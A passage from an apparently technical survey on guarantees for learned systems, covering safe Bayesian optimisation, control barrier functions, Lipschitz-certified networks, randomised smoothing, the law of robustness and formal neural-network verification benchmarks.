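The covering argument can also extend a safe region outwards, one trial at a time. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues published in 2015, looks for the best setting of a machine or treatment without ever trying an unsafe one. It starts from settings already known to be safe. If the score at one of these is at least ℓ and the safety threshold is h, every setting x′ at distance d from it with

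ℓ − L · d ≥ h

is safe as well. SafeOpt then tries an uncertain setting that could either be the best one or enlarge the safe region.

Deep brain stimulation is one application. Suppose the safety threshold is 0 and the patient's comfort score changes by at most 0.3 per milliamp. If the score is 0.6 at 2 mA, every current up to 4 mA is safe. If a trial at 4 mA then gives 0.3, the safe range extends to 5 mA. If a trial at 5 mA gives 0.03, the range extends by only another 0.1 mA. The search therefore takes smaller steps as the scores approach the threshold.

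Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt estimates the scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every setting. The lower limit ℓ is the estimate minus β standard deviations. The safety proof requires a β that depends on the unknown function's norm, a measure of complexity that is very hard to determine in practice. Fiedler and colleagues report that, as far as they know, every implementation has instead used a rule of thumb, such as β = 2.

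Fiedler and colleagues tested the consequences on a randomly generated function of one variable. They gave the algorithm a cautious L, 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid, and ran it 10,000 times from random safe starts. In 2,862 runs, it tried at least one unsafe setting. L was sound, so the rule of thumb probably overestimated the margin at settings already tried, violating the fourth premise. They then proposed a variant whose safety depends on L instead of the norm. In their experiments, it stayed safe and, for several kinds of function, found better settings than existing methods.

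Other researchers have tried to avoid specifying the Lipschitz constant L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) classifies settings as safe using only the statistical model's confidence bounds. However, this moves the assumption into the model. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) notes that many common Gaussian processes already imply Lipschitz functions with high probability.

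SafeOpt is also hard to use in high dimensions. It searches a finite list of candidate settings, and a list fine enough to be useful soon becomes too long as the number of dimensions grows. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) searches along one line at a time, where the safe set is an interval.

### Barrier functions from demonstrations

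A moving system must stay safe over time, not just at one input. A control barrier function reduces this to a condition that engineers can check state by state. It assigns each state, such as the positions and headings of two aircraft, a number h that is positive inside a safe region and negative outside. In every state, there must be a control input that keeps h from falling too fast. The permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does, so the system never leaves the region. For example, h might be allowed to fall by at most 0.2 per second when it is 0.2, and not at all when it is 0.

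*Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu et al., 2020) presents a method for learning h from recordings of safe behaviour, for systems whose equations of motion are known. The method imposes three conditions at sampled states, each with a margin: h must be positive at the demonstrated states, h must be negative in a layer around them, and the limit on how fast h falls must hold under the expert's control input. The covering argument then extends each condition from the samples to the whole region.

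Robey and colleagues checked these conditions in a two-dimensional example. Every state in the demonstrated region lay within 0.0167 of a sample, and the margin for the rate condition was 0.01, so the proof works only if that condition's value changes by no more than 0.6 per unit of distance. They report that all three conditions held, which gave a ring-shaped safe region with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40. However, they used the slope at each sample as the value of L there, and the slope may be greater nearby, so the check is slightly weaker than the theorem requires. They also derived true upper bounds for functions of this type.

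Robey and colleagues' second example had six dimensions and used a neural network for h. Two simulated aircraft flew towards each other and avoided a collision from every initial state tested, but the researchers did not verify the conditions of the theorem. Covering a unit cube to within 0.0167 in the maximum norm takes 900 samples in two dimensions and 729 million in six. They point out that demonstrations can reduce the number by showing which states matter. The rate condition also depends on the Lipschitz constant of the network's gradient. The only general method they knew for bounding that constant was sampling, which again requires estimating a Lipschitz constant from finitely many points, as with L.

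*Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) later applied the same approach to systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes, again assuming that an upper bound on L is available. *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations* (2021) repeated the covering proof.

### Checking closeness while the system runs

Instead of covering a region in advance, a controller can test at each moment whether its current state is close enough to a verified one. Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, store simulated examples that each consist of a state, a control input and the safe state that followed. In operation, the controller averages the control inputs of nearby examples, giving closer ones more weight. A filter then limits how far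 the next state can be from each example's stored next state:

deviation ≤ (1 + T · Lₓ) · (distance between states) + T · Lᵤ · (difference between control inputs)

Here T is the time step, and Lₓ and Lᵤ limit how strongly the system's motion responds to its state and to the control input. If T is 0.001, Lₓ is 10, Lᵤ is 20, the states are 0.02 apart and the control inputs differ by 0.1, the deviation is at most 0.0222. If the stored next state is farther than that from the edge of the safe region, the filter accepts the averaged input. Otherwise, the controller falls back on a cautious default or retrains for the current state. The controller therefore tests premise 3 on each input as it arrives, instead of assuming it holds for all future inputs.

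Kostelac and colleagues tried this on a simulated flexible aircraft wing with five state variables. Over 1,000 runs with random gusts, the wing's peak vertical displacement averaged 6.9 mm, compared with 8.0 mm for a conventional predictive controller and 8.1 mm for a purely learned one. They report overshoot, settling time and smoothness, but not how often the wing exceeded a safety limit or how often the filter rejected an input. The results therefore provide little evidence about the guarantee.

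The guarantee has two weak points. The controller estimates L from tiny changes around the current state, so it could miss a steeper stretch nearby. The inequality also compares the two states under the same gust, but the controller does not measure gusts in operation. As with the wet road in the shuttle example, two states can have identical readings but need different actions. Kostelac and colleagues keep only examples that were safe under representative gusts, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

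### Error bounds in scientific computing

Engineers who replace slow physics simulations with fast approximations need to know how wrong a prediction between two simulated points can be. Chang, Gillette and Maulik (2024), in *Leveraging Interpolation Models and Error Bounds for Verifiable Scientific Machine Learning*, compute limits on this error for several standard methods. One method joins the data points into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and predicts the value at a point inside a triangle as a weighted average of the values at its corners. It assumes the data have little or no noise.

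The error limit is much tighter if the slope of the true function is also Lipschitz, with constant γ. The error is then at most a multiple of γh², where h is the size of the largest triangle. The multiple is bigger for thin triangles and in higher dimensions. With an ordinary Lipschitz bound, the guaranteed error shrinks only in proportion to h, so reducing it to a hundredth takes 100 times as many points along each axis, or 10,000 times as many in two dimensions. The stronger assumption takes 10 times as many along each axis, which is 100 times as many in two dimensions but 10^10 times as many in ten. Finite data cannot establish γ, just as they cannot establish L.

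For a point outside the convex hull of the data, Chang and colleagues use the prediction at the nearest point of the hull and increase the error limit by L times the distance between the two points. They consider this reasonable just outside the hull, but warn that the error can become extremely large farther away.

Their main case study predicts the ratio of lift to drag from images of wing sections. An image has too many dimensions for this kind of interpolation, so they first use a neural network to compress it into a short list of numbers. The error limit depends on what the compression preserves. If two wing sections with different ratios compress to the same numbers, they get the same prediction, and adding more data points cannot make it right for both.

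## Certificates from bounded sensitivity, and what they cost

A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant L guarantees that the output changes slowly across the whole input space, which is the first premise of the smoothness argument. Engineers can compute the bound from the finished weights or enforce it during training. The bound also gives each answer a certified radius, but certification reduces accuracy and requires a larger network and more training data.

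### From a score gap to a radius

Suppose a classifier's list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the input moves by r, the list of scores moves by at most L · r. The answer changes only if the runner-up catches the top score. The shortest way to close a gap of M is to lower the top score by M/2 and raise the runner-up by M/2, which moves the list by √((M/2)² + (M/2)²), or M/√2. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

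r < M / (√2 · L).

If "cat" scores 2.0, "dog" scores 1.4 and L is 1, the gap is 0.6 and the certified radius is 0.42. If L is 10, the same gap gives a radius of 0.042.

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, has a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but a change of about 0.07 in the worst direction closes it. Its L must therefore be at least 10.2 / (√2 × 0.07), or about 100. A network designed to have L = 1 has a gap of just 0.34, which gives it a certified radius of about 0.24. The gap alone doesn't measure stability, because it has to be divided by L.

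### Building networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1

A network applies its layers one after another, so its L is at most the product of the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by a factor of at most 6. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof. A ReLU never stretches distances. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, its constant is the matrix's spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens any vector.

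The product can greatly overstate L. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. With no ReLU between them, the pair returns every input unchanged, so its true constant is 1. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks, so no known method stays fast as the networks grow. Solving a matrix optimisation problem gives a much tighter bound, but the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

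The alternative is to build the network from matrices that preserve distances, so that the product is exactly 1. These are the orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input. Such a matrix W satisfies WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the matrix that changes nothing. For any inputs x and y,

|W(x − y)|² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = |x − y|².

Developers can keep the matrices orthogonal in several ways. Some add a penalty to the training objective, but Brau and colleagues point out that this makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. Others train an unconstrained matrix θ and convert it into an orthogonal one with the formula exp(θ − θᵀ). In the 2 × 2 case, the off-diagonal entries of θ − θᵀ are a number and its negative, and the formula turns that number into an angle of rotation, so the layer is a rotation whatever the values in θ. A third approach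 starts with orthogonal matrices and updates them only in steps that keep them orthogonal.

A network with L = 1 can have tiny certified radii if its score gaps are small, so training has to widen the gaps too. A radius of 0.14 requires a gap of 0.2, and a radius of 1 requires a gap of 1.41. The GloRo method adds an "abstain" class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 · L · ε, where ε is the desired radius. This class has the highest score whenever the gap between the top two original classes is too small to certify ε. Ordinary training treats abstaining as an error and widens the gap.

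In principle, limiting L doesn't prevent a network from approximating a function that changes slowly. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that ReLU networks with L = 1 can approximate any function with L = 1 as closely as desired, when each layer adds a correction to its input. The proof covers only networks with a single output on a bounded region, and it doesn't show that training will find a suitable network.

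### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a similar bound without inspecting the weights. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs any classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class. Nearby inputs produce distributions of noisy copies that largely overlap, so the share of copies assigned to each class changes gradually with the input, even where the original classifier's output changes abruptly.

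The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that a noisy copy votes for the leading class and for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of each vote probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. The gap between two of these values can therefore shrink by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, which gives a certified radius of

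(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. This radius comes from the case where the original classifier's two classes meet at a flat boundary. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the input's side, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations away, which is 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. The theorem guarantees that no other shape of boundary could make the voting classifier's answer change at a smaller distance, but the original classifier's answer may still change much closer to the input.

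The vote probabilities have to be estimated from a finite number of votes. Even if all of 1,000 copies vote for the same class, p₁ can only be shown to be at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which limits the radius to 2.46σ. Ten thousand unanimous votes raise the limit only to 3.20σ. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that smoothing typically takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, so most studies certify no more than 1,000 test images. They also consider an error rate of up to 0.1% too high for security-critical uses, though their own method competes with smoothing and such a rate would be acceptable for many other uses. A Lipschitz network needs only one run, and its certificate is deterministic.

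### How far the certificates reach

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt has the strongest published results for Lipschitz networks on most of the standard image tests. It replaces the usual filters, which combine neighbouring pixels, with a shift that moves some of the image's features one position up, down, left or right. Shifting preserves distances exactly, and Hu and colleagues proved that, among a common type of filter applied to one channel at a time, only shifts do so, with or without a change of sign. LipNeXt also trains efficiently enough to reach two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

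The table gives LipNeXt's certified accuracy at each radius, which is the share of test images that it both classifies correctly and certifies. Brightness runs from 0 to 1. The CIFAR networks also trained on artificially generated images.

| Test images | Ordinary accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
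| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% | – |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), trained for radius 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), trained for radius 1 | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

This is substantial progress, since the best earlier Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% on ImageNet at radius 1. But the radii are small compared with the differences between real photographs. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 brightness values, and brightening all of them by t moves the image by t × √3,072, or about 55t. A radius of 0.42 therefore allows a uniform brightening of less than two of the 255 steps in which cameras usually record brightness. A 224 × 224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values, so brightening it by one step moves it by 1.5,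 which is outside a radius of 1.

If two unrelated photographs typically differ by a quarter of the brightness range at each value, they are about 14 apart at CIFAR's size and 97 apart at ImageNet's. These distances are roughly 33 and 97 times the largest radii in the table. Even random camera noise of 1% of the brightness range moves an ImageNet photograph by about 3.9, which the certificate does not cover, although such noise rarely changes a network's answer. Two different photographs, such as a street in sunshine and the same street in snow, are therefore far outside each other's certified neighbourhoods. Covering the space between them would require the exponential number of checks described in the previous section.

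Smoothing has the same difficulty in high dimensions. Certifying that the answer stays the same when every brightness value can change by up to 8/255 requires a Euclidean radius of 1.7 for a CIFAR image and 12.2 for the larger photograph. With 10,000 unanimous votes, σ would have to be at least 0.54 for the CIFAR image and 3.8 for the photograph. The second figure is nearly four times the brightness range, so the noise would obscure the picture. For a fixed change per pixel, the noise required grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

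The system can compute a certificate for each input it receives, so the input need not be close to a test image that has been checked. But this certificate only guarantees stability. Nobody has checked whether the answer at the new input is safe, and a large radius is no evidence that the input is familiar. Hein and colleagues proved that the score gap of a ReLU network eventually grows in proportion to distance along almost every ray from the origin. Since L stays fixed, the certified radius also grows in proportion to distance. A meaningless input far from the training data can therefore have a larger certified radius than a clear photograph of a cat.

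### Why attention layers have no finite constant

These guarantees do not carry over to attention layers, which language models and many image models use. For each token, an attention layer calculates how relevant every other token is and returns an average weighted by relevance. The weights depend on products of the input with itself, so one token's effect can grow without limit as the others get larger.

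Consider an attention layer with three tokens, each represented by a single number: q, a and −a. The output for the first token is the average of the three numbers, with weights proportional to e^(q·q), e^(q·a) and e^(−q·a). When q is 0, the weights are equal and the average is 0. If a is 10, increasing q to 0.1 raises the output to about 5.8, so the output moves 58 times as far as the input. If a is 100, increasing q to 0.01 raises the output to about 57.5, or 5,750 times as far. This ratio grows without limit as a increases, so no finite L bounds it for all inputs.

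Luo and colleagues prove that softmax, the step that turns relevance scores into weights, has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2, whereas some earlier work put it at 1. Softmax is therefore not what makes attention's sensitivity unbounded. If token size is limited, the attention layer has a finite constant, but it can be very large. Transformers, the networks built around attention, often control token size with layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues point out that layer normalisation itself amplifies changes without limit as the numbers within a token become nearly equal.

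Researchers have redesigned attention to limit its steepness. One version measures relevance by the squared distance between tokens instead of their product, but its bound gets worse as the text gets longer. LipsFormer replaces every component of the transformer with one that has a finite constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older type of image network. They consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification. A later section covers certificates for text, which use different measures of distance.

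### False certificates from bugs and rounding

The certified radius follows from a theorem, but the program that computes it can be wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable faults in the published software for GloRo. The most serious was a bug in how it computed L for networks with small weights. They trained a digit classifier with no special protection, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This hardly affects the network's answers or its true steepness, but it made the software compute far too small an L. The software then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58. Out of 10,000 test images, Tobler and colleagues found 8,682 certified images whose answer could be altered by a change within that radius.

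Another bug made the software certify an output at any radius if all its scores were equal, even though the gap was zero. Someone with access to the weights could search for an input that produced such a tie. The third bug came from rounding, which could turn a very small L into exactly 0, implying an infinite radius.

Tobler and colleagues also criticise power iteration, a standard way of computing spectral norms. It applies the matrix repeatedly to one vector and measures how much that vector stretches, so the estimate approaches the true norm from below. If it returned 0.9 instead of 1 for each of ten layers, the estimate of L would be 0.35 instead of 1, and the radius would be almost three times too large. Estimating steepness from tests has a similar problem, because tests can never show that the steepness is small. Tobler and colleagues built a new certifier that uses Gram iteration,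 which approaches the norm from above, and proved with a program verifier that the code meets its specification.

Even this certifier could issue false certificates, because its proof assumes exact arithmetic, while real networks round after every step. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, notes that a network with rounding has no Lipschitz constant, since rounding can make two outputs differ by a fixed amount however close the inputs are. Murray found pairs of inputs that refuted certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search through ordinary images found no false certificates at the radii the classifiers were designed for, 0.14 to 0.3.

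Murray then changed the weights to make rounding errors much larger. He added 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and had the next layer subtract its effect. The additions almost perfectly cancel in exact arithmetic, but in the common 32-bit format, numbers near a million are spaced 0.0625 apart, so 0.15 plus 1,000,000 minus 1,000,000 gives 0.125. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the verified certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. Similar changes to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9% of those issued.

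Rounding seems unlikely to matter at useful radii for a network that its users trained themselves. It matters more when an untrusted party supplies the weights, because accuracy and the certificate both look normal. Murray calculates a separate limit on the rounding error throughout the neighbourhood and requires the score gap to exceed that as well. This takes milliseconds per input and reduces certified accuracy only slightly on all the networks tested except the CIFAR-10 one. LipNeXt trains with even coarser, 16-bit numbers, and Brau and colleagues caution that its value of L therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole process.

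### The law of robustness

A small L may also require a very large network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that if a model with p parameters fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise should allow, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

L ≥ √(n · d / p).

In the extreme case, every label is a coin flip, either +1 or −1. In its simplest form, the theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any slowly changing function stays close to its average on nearly all of them. Such a function cannot be near +1 on a large share of the inputs and near −1 on another large share, so one of those two sets has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). Since about half the labels have each sign, a slowly changing function chosen independently of the data fits all n examples with probability at most about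 e^(−nd/L²).

A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. The chance that at least one of them fits is therefore at most about e^p · e^(−nd/L²), which is tiny unless p ≥ nd/L². Rearranging that inequality gives the law.

A standard collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so n · d is about 47 million. For a network with 470,000 parameters, the formula gives an L of about √100, or 10. Reducing L to 1 would take about 47 million parameters, 784 times the number of images. These figures show how L scales, but they are not proven minimums. The theorem's full statement also multiplies the bound by the gap between the noise level and the fit's error, both measured as squared error, and divides it by at least 512 for typical inputs. If that gap is 0.1, the proven lower bound on L for the 470,000-parameter network is below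 0.002.

The law also requires that the labels contain some noise, that the parameters not be astronomically large, and that a small change in them have a limited effect on the function. Isoperimetry holds for normally distributed data and for points spread evenly over a sphere. A mixture of such distributions may not satisfy it, but Bubeck and Sellke extend the theorem to mixtures with few components relative to the number of examples. They do not prove that photographs satisfy isoperimetry or form such a mixture. The law does not apply if developers stop training before the network starts to fit the noise.

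In an estimate they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke guess that the effective dimension of ImageNet photographs is about a hundredth of their number of values, which would mean that a smooth, accurate network needs between 10 and 100 billion parameters. LipNeXt, with two billion, is below that range. Because its L cannot rise above 1, under the law a shortage of parameters would make it fit the data poorly rather than make it steeper. Hu and colleagues say that Lipschitz networks often underfit, and they found that quadrupling LipNeXt's width raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Both observations are consistent with the law, but limitations of the design or the training method could also explain them.

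Under the law, a smooth fit requires many parameters, but having many parameters doesn't guarantee that a network will be smooth or predict well. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits every example using about n · d parameters. It places a gentle bump over each training input, as high as that input's label, and each bump falls to zero at a distance of 1. When the inputs are at least that far apart, the function fits perfectly and has a modest L. But it predicts 0 for every input that isn't close to a training example, so smoothness and a perfect fit don't guarantee correct predictions on other inputs.

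Learning a function that is smooth everywhere also takes computation. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning II*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) give a method for normally distributed inputs that returns a function whose Lipschitz constant is guaranteed to be at most a chosen λ. The number of examples and the running time are both about (d + 1) raised to a power that depends on λ/ε, where d is the dimension and ε is the permitted average error. For a fixed λ and ε, both grow only polynomially with d, whereas the number of checks needed to cover a region grows exponentially. But the exponent rises as ε shrinks, and the method guarantees accuracy only on average, even though it guarantees that the function changes slowly everywhere.

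### Accuracy, data and labels that change

Networks with larger certified radii usually have lower ordinary accuracy. The same two-billion-parameter LipNeXt design classified 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly when Hu and colleagues trained it for a radius of 0.14, but 41.0% when they trained it for a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10, an older Lipschitz network, AOL, has higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42 than a LipNeXt trained without generated images (49.0% against 43.3%), but lower ordinary accuracy (71.6% against 85.0%).

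*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured wide separation between classes in common image datasets, which suggests that this trade-off isn't inevitable for them, contrary to what some researchers have argued. This doesn't contradict the law of robustness, which applies only when labels are noisy. The separation implies that much of the loss comes from current networks, training methods and amounts of data. Better methods might therefore recover it, although a suitable classifier could exist and still be impossible to find with a practical number of examples.

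More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. Prach and Lampert (2025), whose measurements Brau and colleagues summarise, found that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training images. Each doubling adds about 5 percentage points, so a gain of 20 points would take 16 times as many images if the trend continued. Some of these images can be artificially generated. Adding generated images to the training data of a 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.42 from 43.3% to 54.9%. Without generated images, enlarging the same network from 64 to 256 million parameters had improved its ordinary accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at that radius.

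Even with unlimited data, a certified radius can be too large. Suppose a change of 1.2 turns a handwritten 3 into an 8. If a classifier reads the 3 correctly with a certified radius of 1.5, the certificate guarantees that it will misread the 8 as a 3. Such errors come from excessive invariance, meaning the answer stays the same when it should change. They violate the second premise of the smoothness argument, that the safe output changes slowly, and they explain the failures that Tramèr and colleagues found in a certified digit classifier.

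That classifier's certificate allowed a change of 0.4 in each of 784 pixels, which can add up to a Euclidean distance of 11.2. Murray's experiments used a radius of 0.3, which is equivalent to changing one pixel by 0.3. A change that small is very unlikely to turn one digit into another, but the radius is also too small to include a digit in someone else's handwriting. To certify larger changes safely, developers would have to know which of them leave the right answer unchanged, and they cannot learn that from a bound on the network's steepness.

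## Formal verification of every input in a stated region

A bound on a network's steepness has to hold across the whole input space, so it is often too loose to be useful. Formal verification instead works out what one network can output on one region of inputs. A program called a verifier takes the network, the region and a property that the outputs should have. It tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in the region or to find an input that violates it, called a counterexample. The proof doesn't require checked points or an output that changes slowly, but somebody has to specify the region and the property.

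### Bounding a small network by hand

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 3, and two ReLU neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The property to verify is that the output never exceeds 1.2. The output is 0 while x is negative, rises to 1 at x = 1 and falls to −1 at x = 3, so the property holds. A verifier can't plot the output of a network with thousands of inputs, so it calculates limits on each layer's values in turn.

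The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest values each neuron can take. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and h₂ between 0 and 2, so the output is at most 3 − 2 × 0 = 3. This interval bound is valid but too loose to prove the property, because it combines the largest h₁, which occurs at x = 3, with the smallest h₂, which occurs only when x is 1 or less.

Linear relaxation gives tighter limits because it keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses the bent graph of a ReLU between two straight lines. If the number z entering the ReLU lies between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, then

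αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For h₁, the limits are −1 and 3, so the upper line is 0.75x + 0.75. The output subtracts h₂, so h₂ needs a lower line, and α = 0.375 gives 0.375(x − 1). Together these give

output ≤ 0.75x + 0.75 − 0.75(x − 1) = 1.5.

That is half the interval bound but still more than 1.2, and no other α gives a lower figure.

The verifier can now split the region at x = 0, where h₁ bends. Between −1 and 0, both neurons are 0, so the output is 0. Between 0 and 3, h₁ is exactly x, and choosing α = 0.5 for h₂ gives an output of at most x − (x − 1) = 1. Both parts satisfy the property, so the whole region does. The interval method can also prove the property by splitting, but it needs more pieces. Cuts at 1.2, 1.6 and 2.4 give four pieces with upper limits of 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.2.

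This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier splits a piece only when its bounds are inconclusive, and it stops when it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools have converged on branch and bound with linear relaxation, run on graphics processors.

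A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time. An incomplete one may stop without an answer, as linear relaxation alone would have done at 1.5. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* notes that incomplete verifiers are typically still sound, so any proof they report is valid.

### A specification for aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified an experimental neural-network version of it in *Reluplex*. This version has 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and a weak or strong turn left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

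Because the inputs are physical quantities, engineers could write down in advance what the networks should do. One property concerns an intruder that is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and flying almost directly towards the aircraft. Both aircraft are travelling at 960 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. This is a complete specification, consisting of a five-dimensional box of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Testing 100 values of each input would take 10 billion runs and still leave inputs untested.

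The competition checks four of the ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Katz and colleagues' original runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. A counterexample shows that the property fails somewhere in the region, but not how often an aircraft would encounter such an input.

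### What the tools can verify

The competition, VNN-COMP, has run every year since 2020. In 2025, the organisers ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks (sets of problems) and nine additional ones. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular problems, or 95%. NeuralSAT came second with 90%, while NNV solved 41%. These totals somewhat overstate what the tools can do, because 1,080 of the problems concern two tiny text classifiers. The table gives the winner's results on six benchmarks.

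| Benchmark | Parameters | Input numbers | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (short texts) | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
| ViT (image transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
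| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. VGGNet16 is the largest network in the competition, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner left 75 of their 200 problems unsolved, with each brightness value allowed to change by only one of 255 steps. The problems' designers had removed those that a basic method could solve easily, but had also simplified the networks by using only two or three layers and replacing layer normalisation.

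Frontier models are far beyond this range. Developers rarely publish the sizes of these models, but Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two transformers. Faster verifiers would narrow this gap, but proving that a model never gives a harmful answer would still require a formal definition of a harmful answer.

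Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers ruled 55 answers from SobolBox incorrect, along with five from NeuralSAT and two from CORA. SobolBox relies on sampled points, and its developer acknowledges that its claimed proofs are unsound, so the other tools' errors are more worrying. One benchmark consists of 50 problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof is probably a mistake. CORA reported 18 proofs on that benchmark and NeuralSAT reported 12. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples.

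Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have to take a claimed proof on trust if the tool doesn't output it. Kaulen and colleagues therefore hope to eventually require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 regular problems for the competition held in July 2026. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came second. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Writing a competitive verifier has evidently become much easier, but the largest network in the competition still had 138 million parameters.

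### Computing cost in the worst case

Each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network either passes its input on or outputs zero, so there are up to 2^300 combinations of states, or about 2 × 10^90. Branch and bound usually eliminates almost all of them without examining each one. However, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every network.

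The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, for false or true, and the puzzle requires "A or B". The neuron ReLU(1 − A − B) outputs 0 if at least one of them is 1, and 1 if both are 0. The network has one such neuron for each requirement, and the sum of their outputs is the number of requirements the inputs break. Further neurons rule out fractional inputs. The puzzle has a solution exactly when the total can be 0, so a verifier that was always fast could solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

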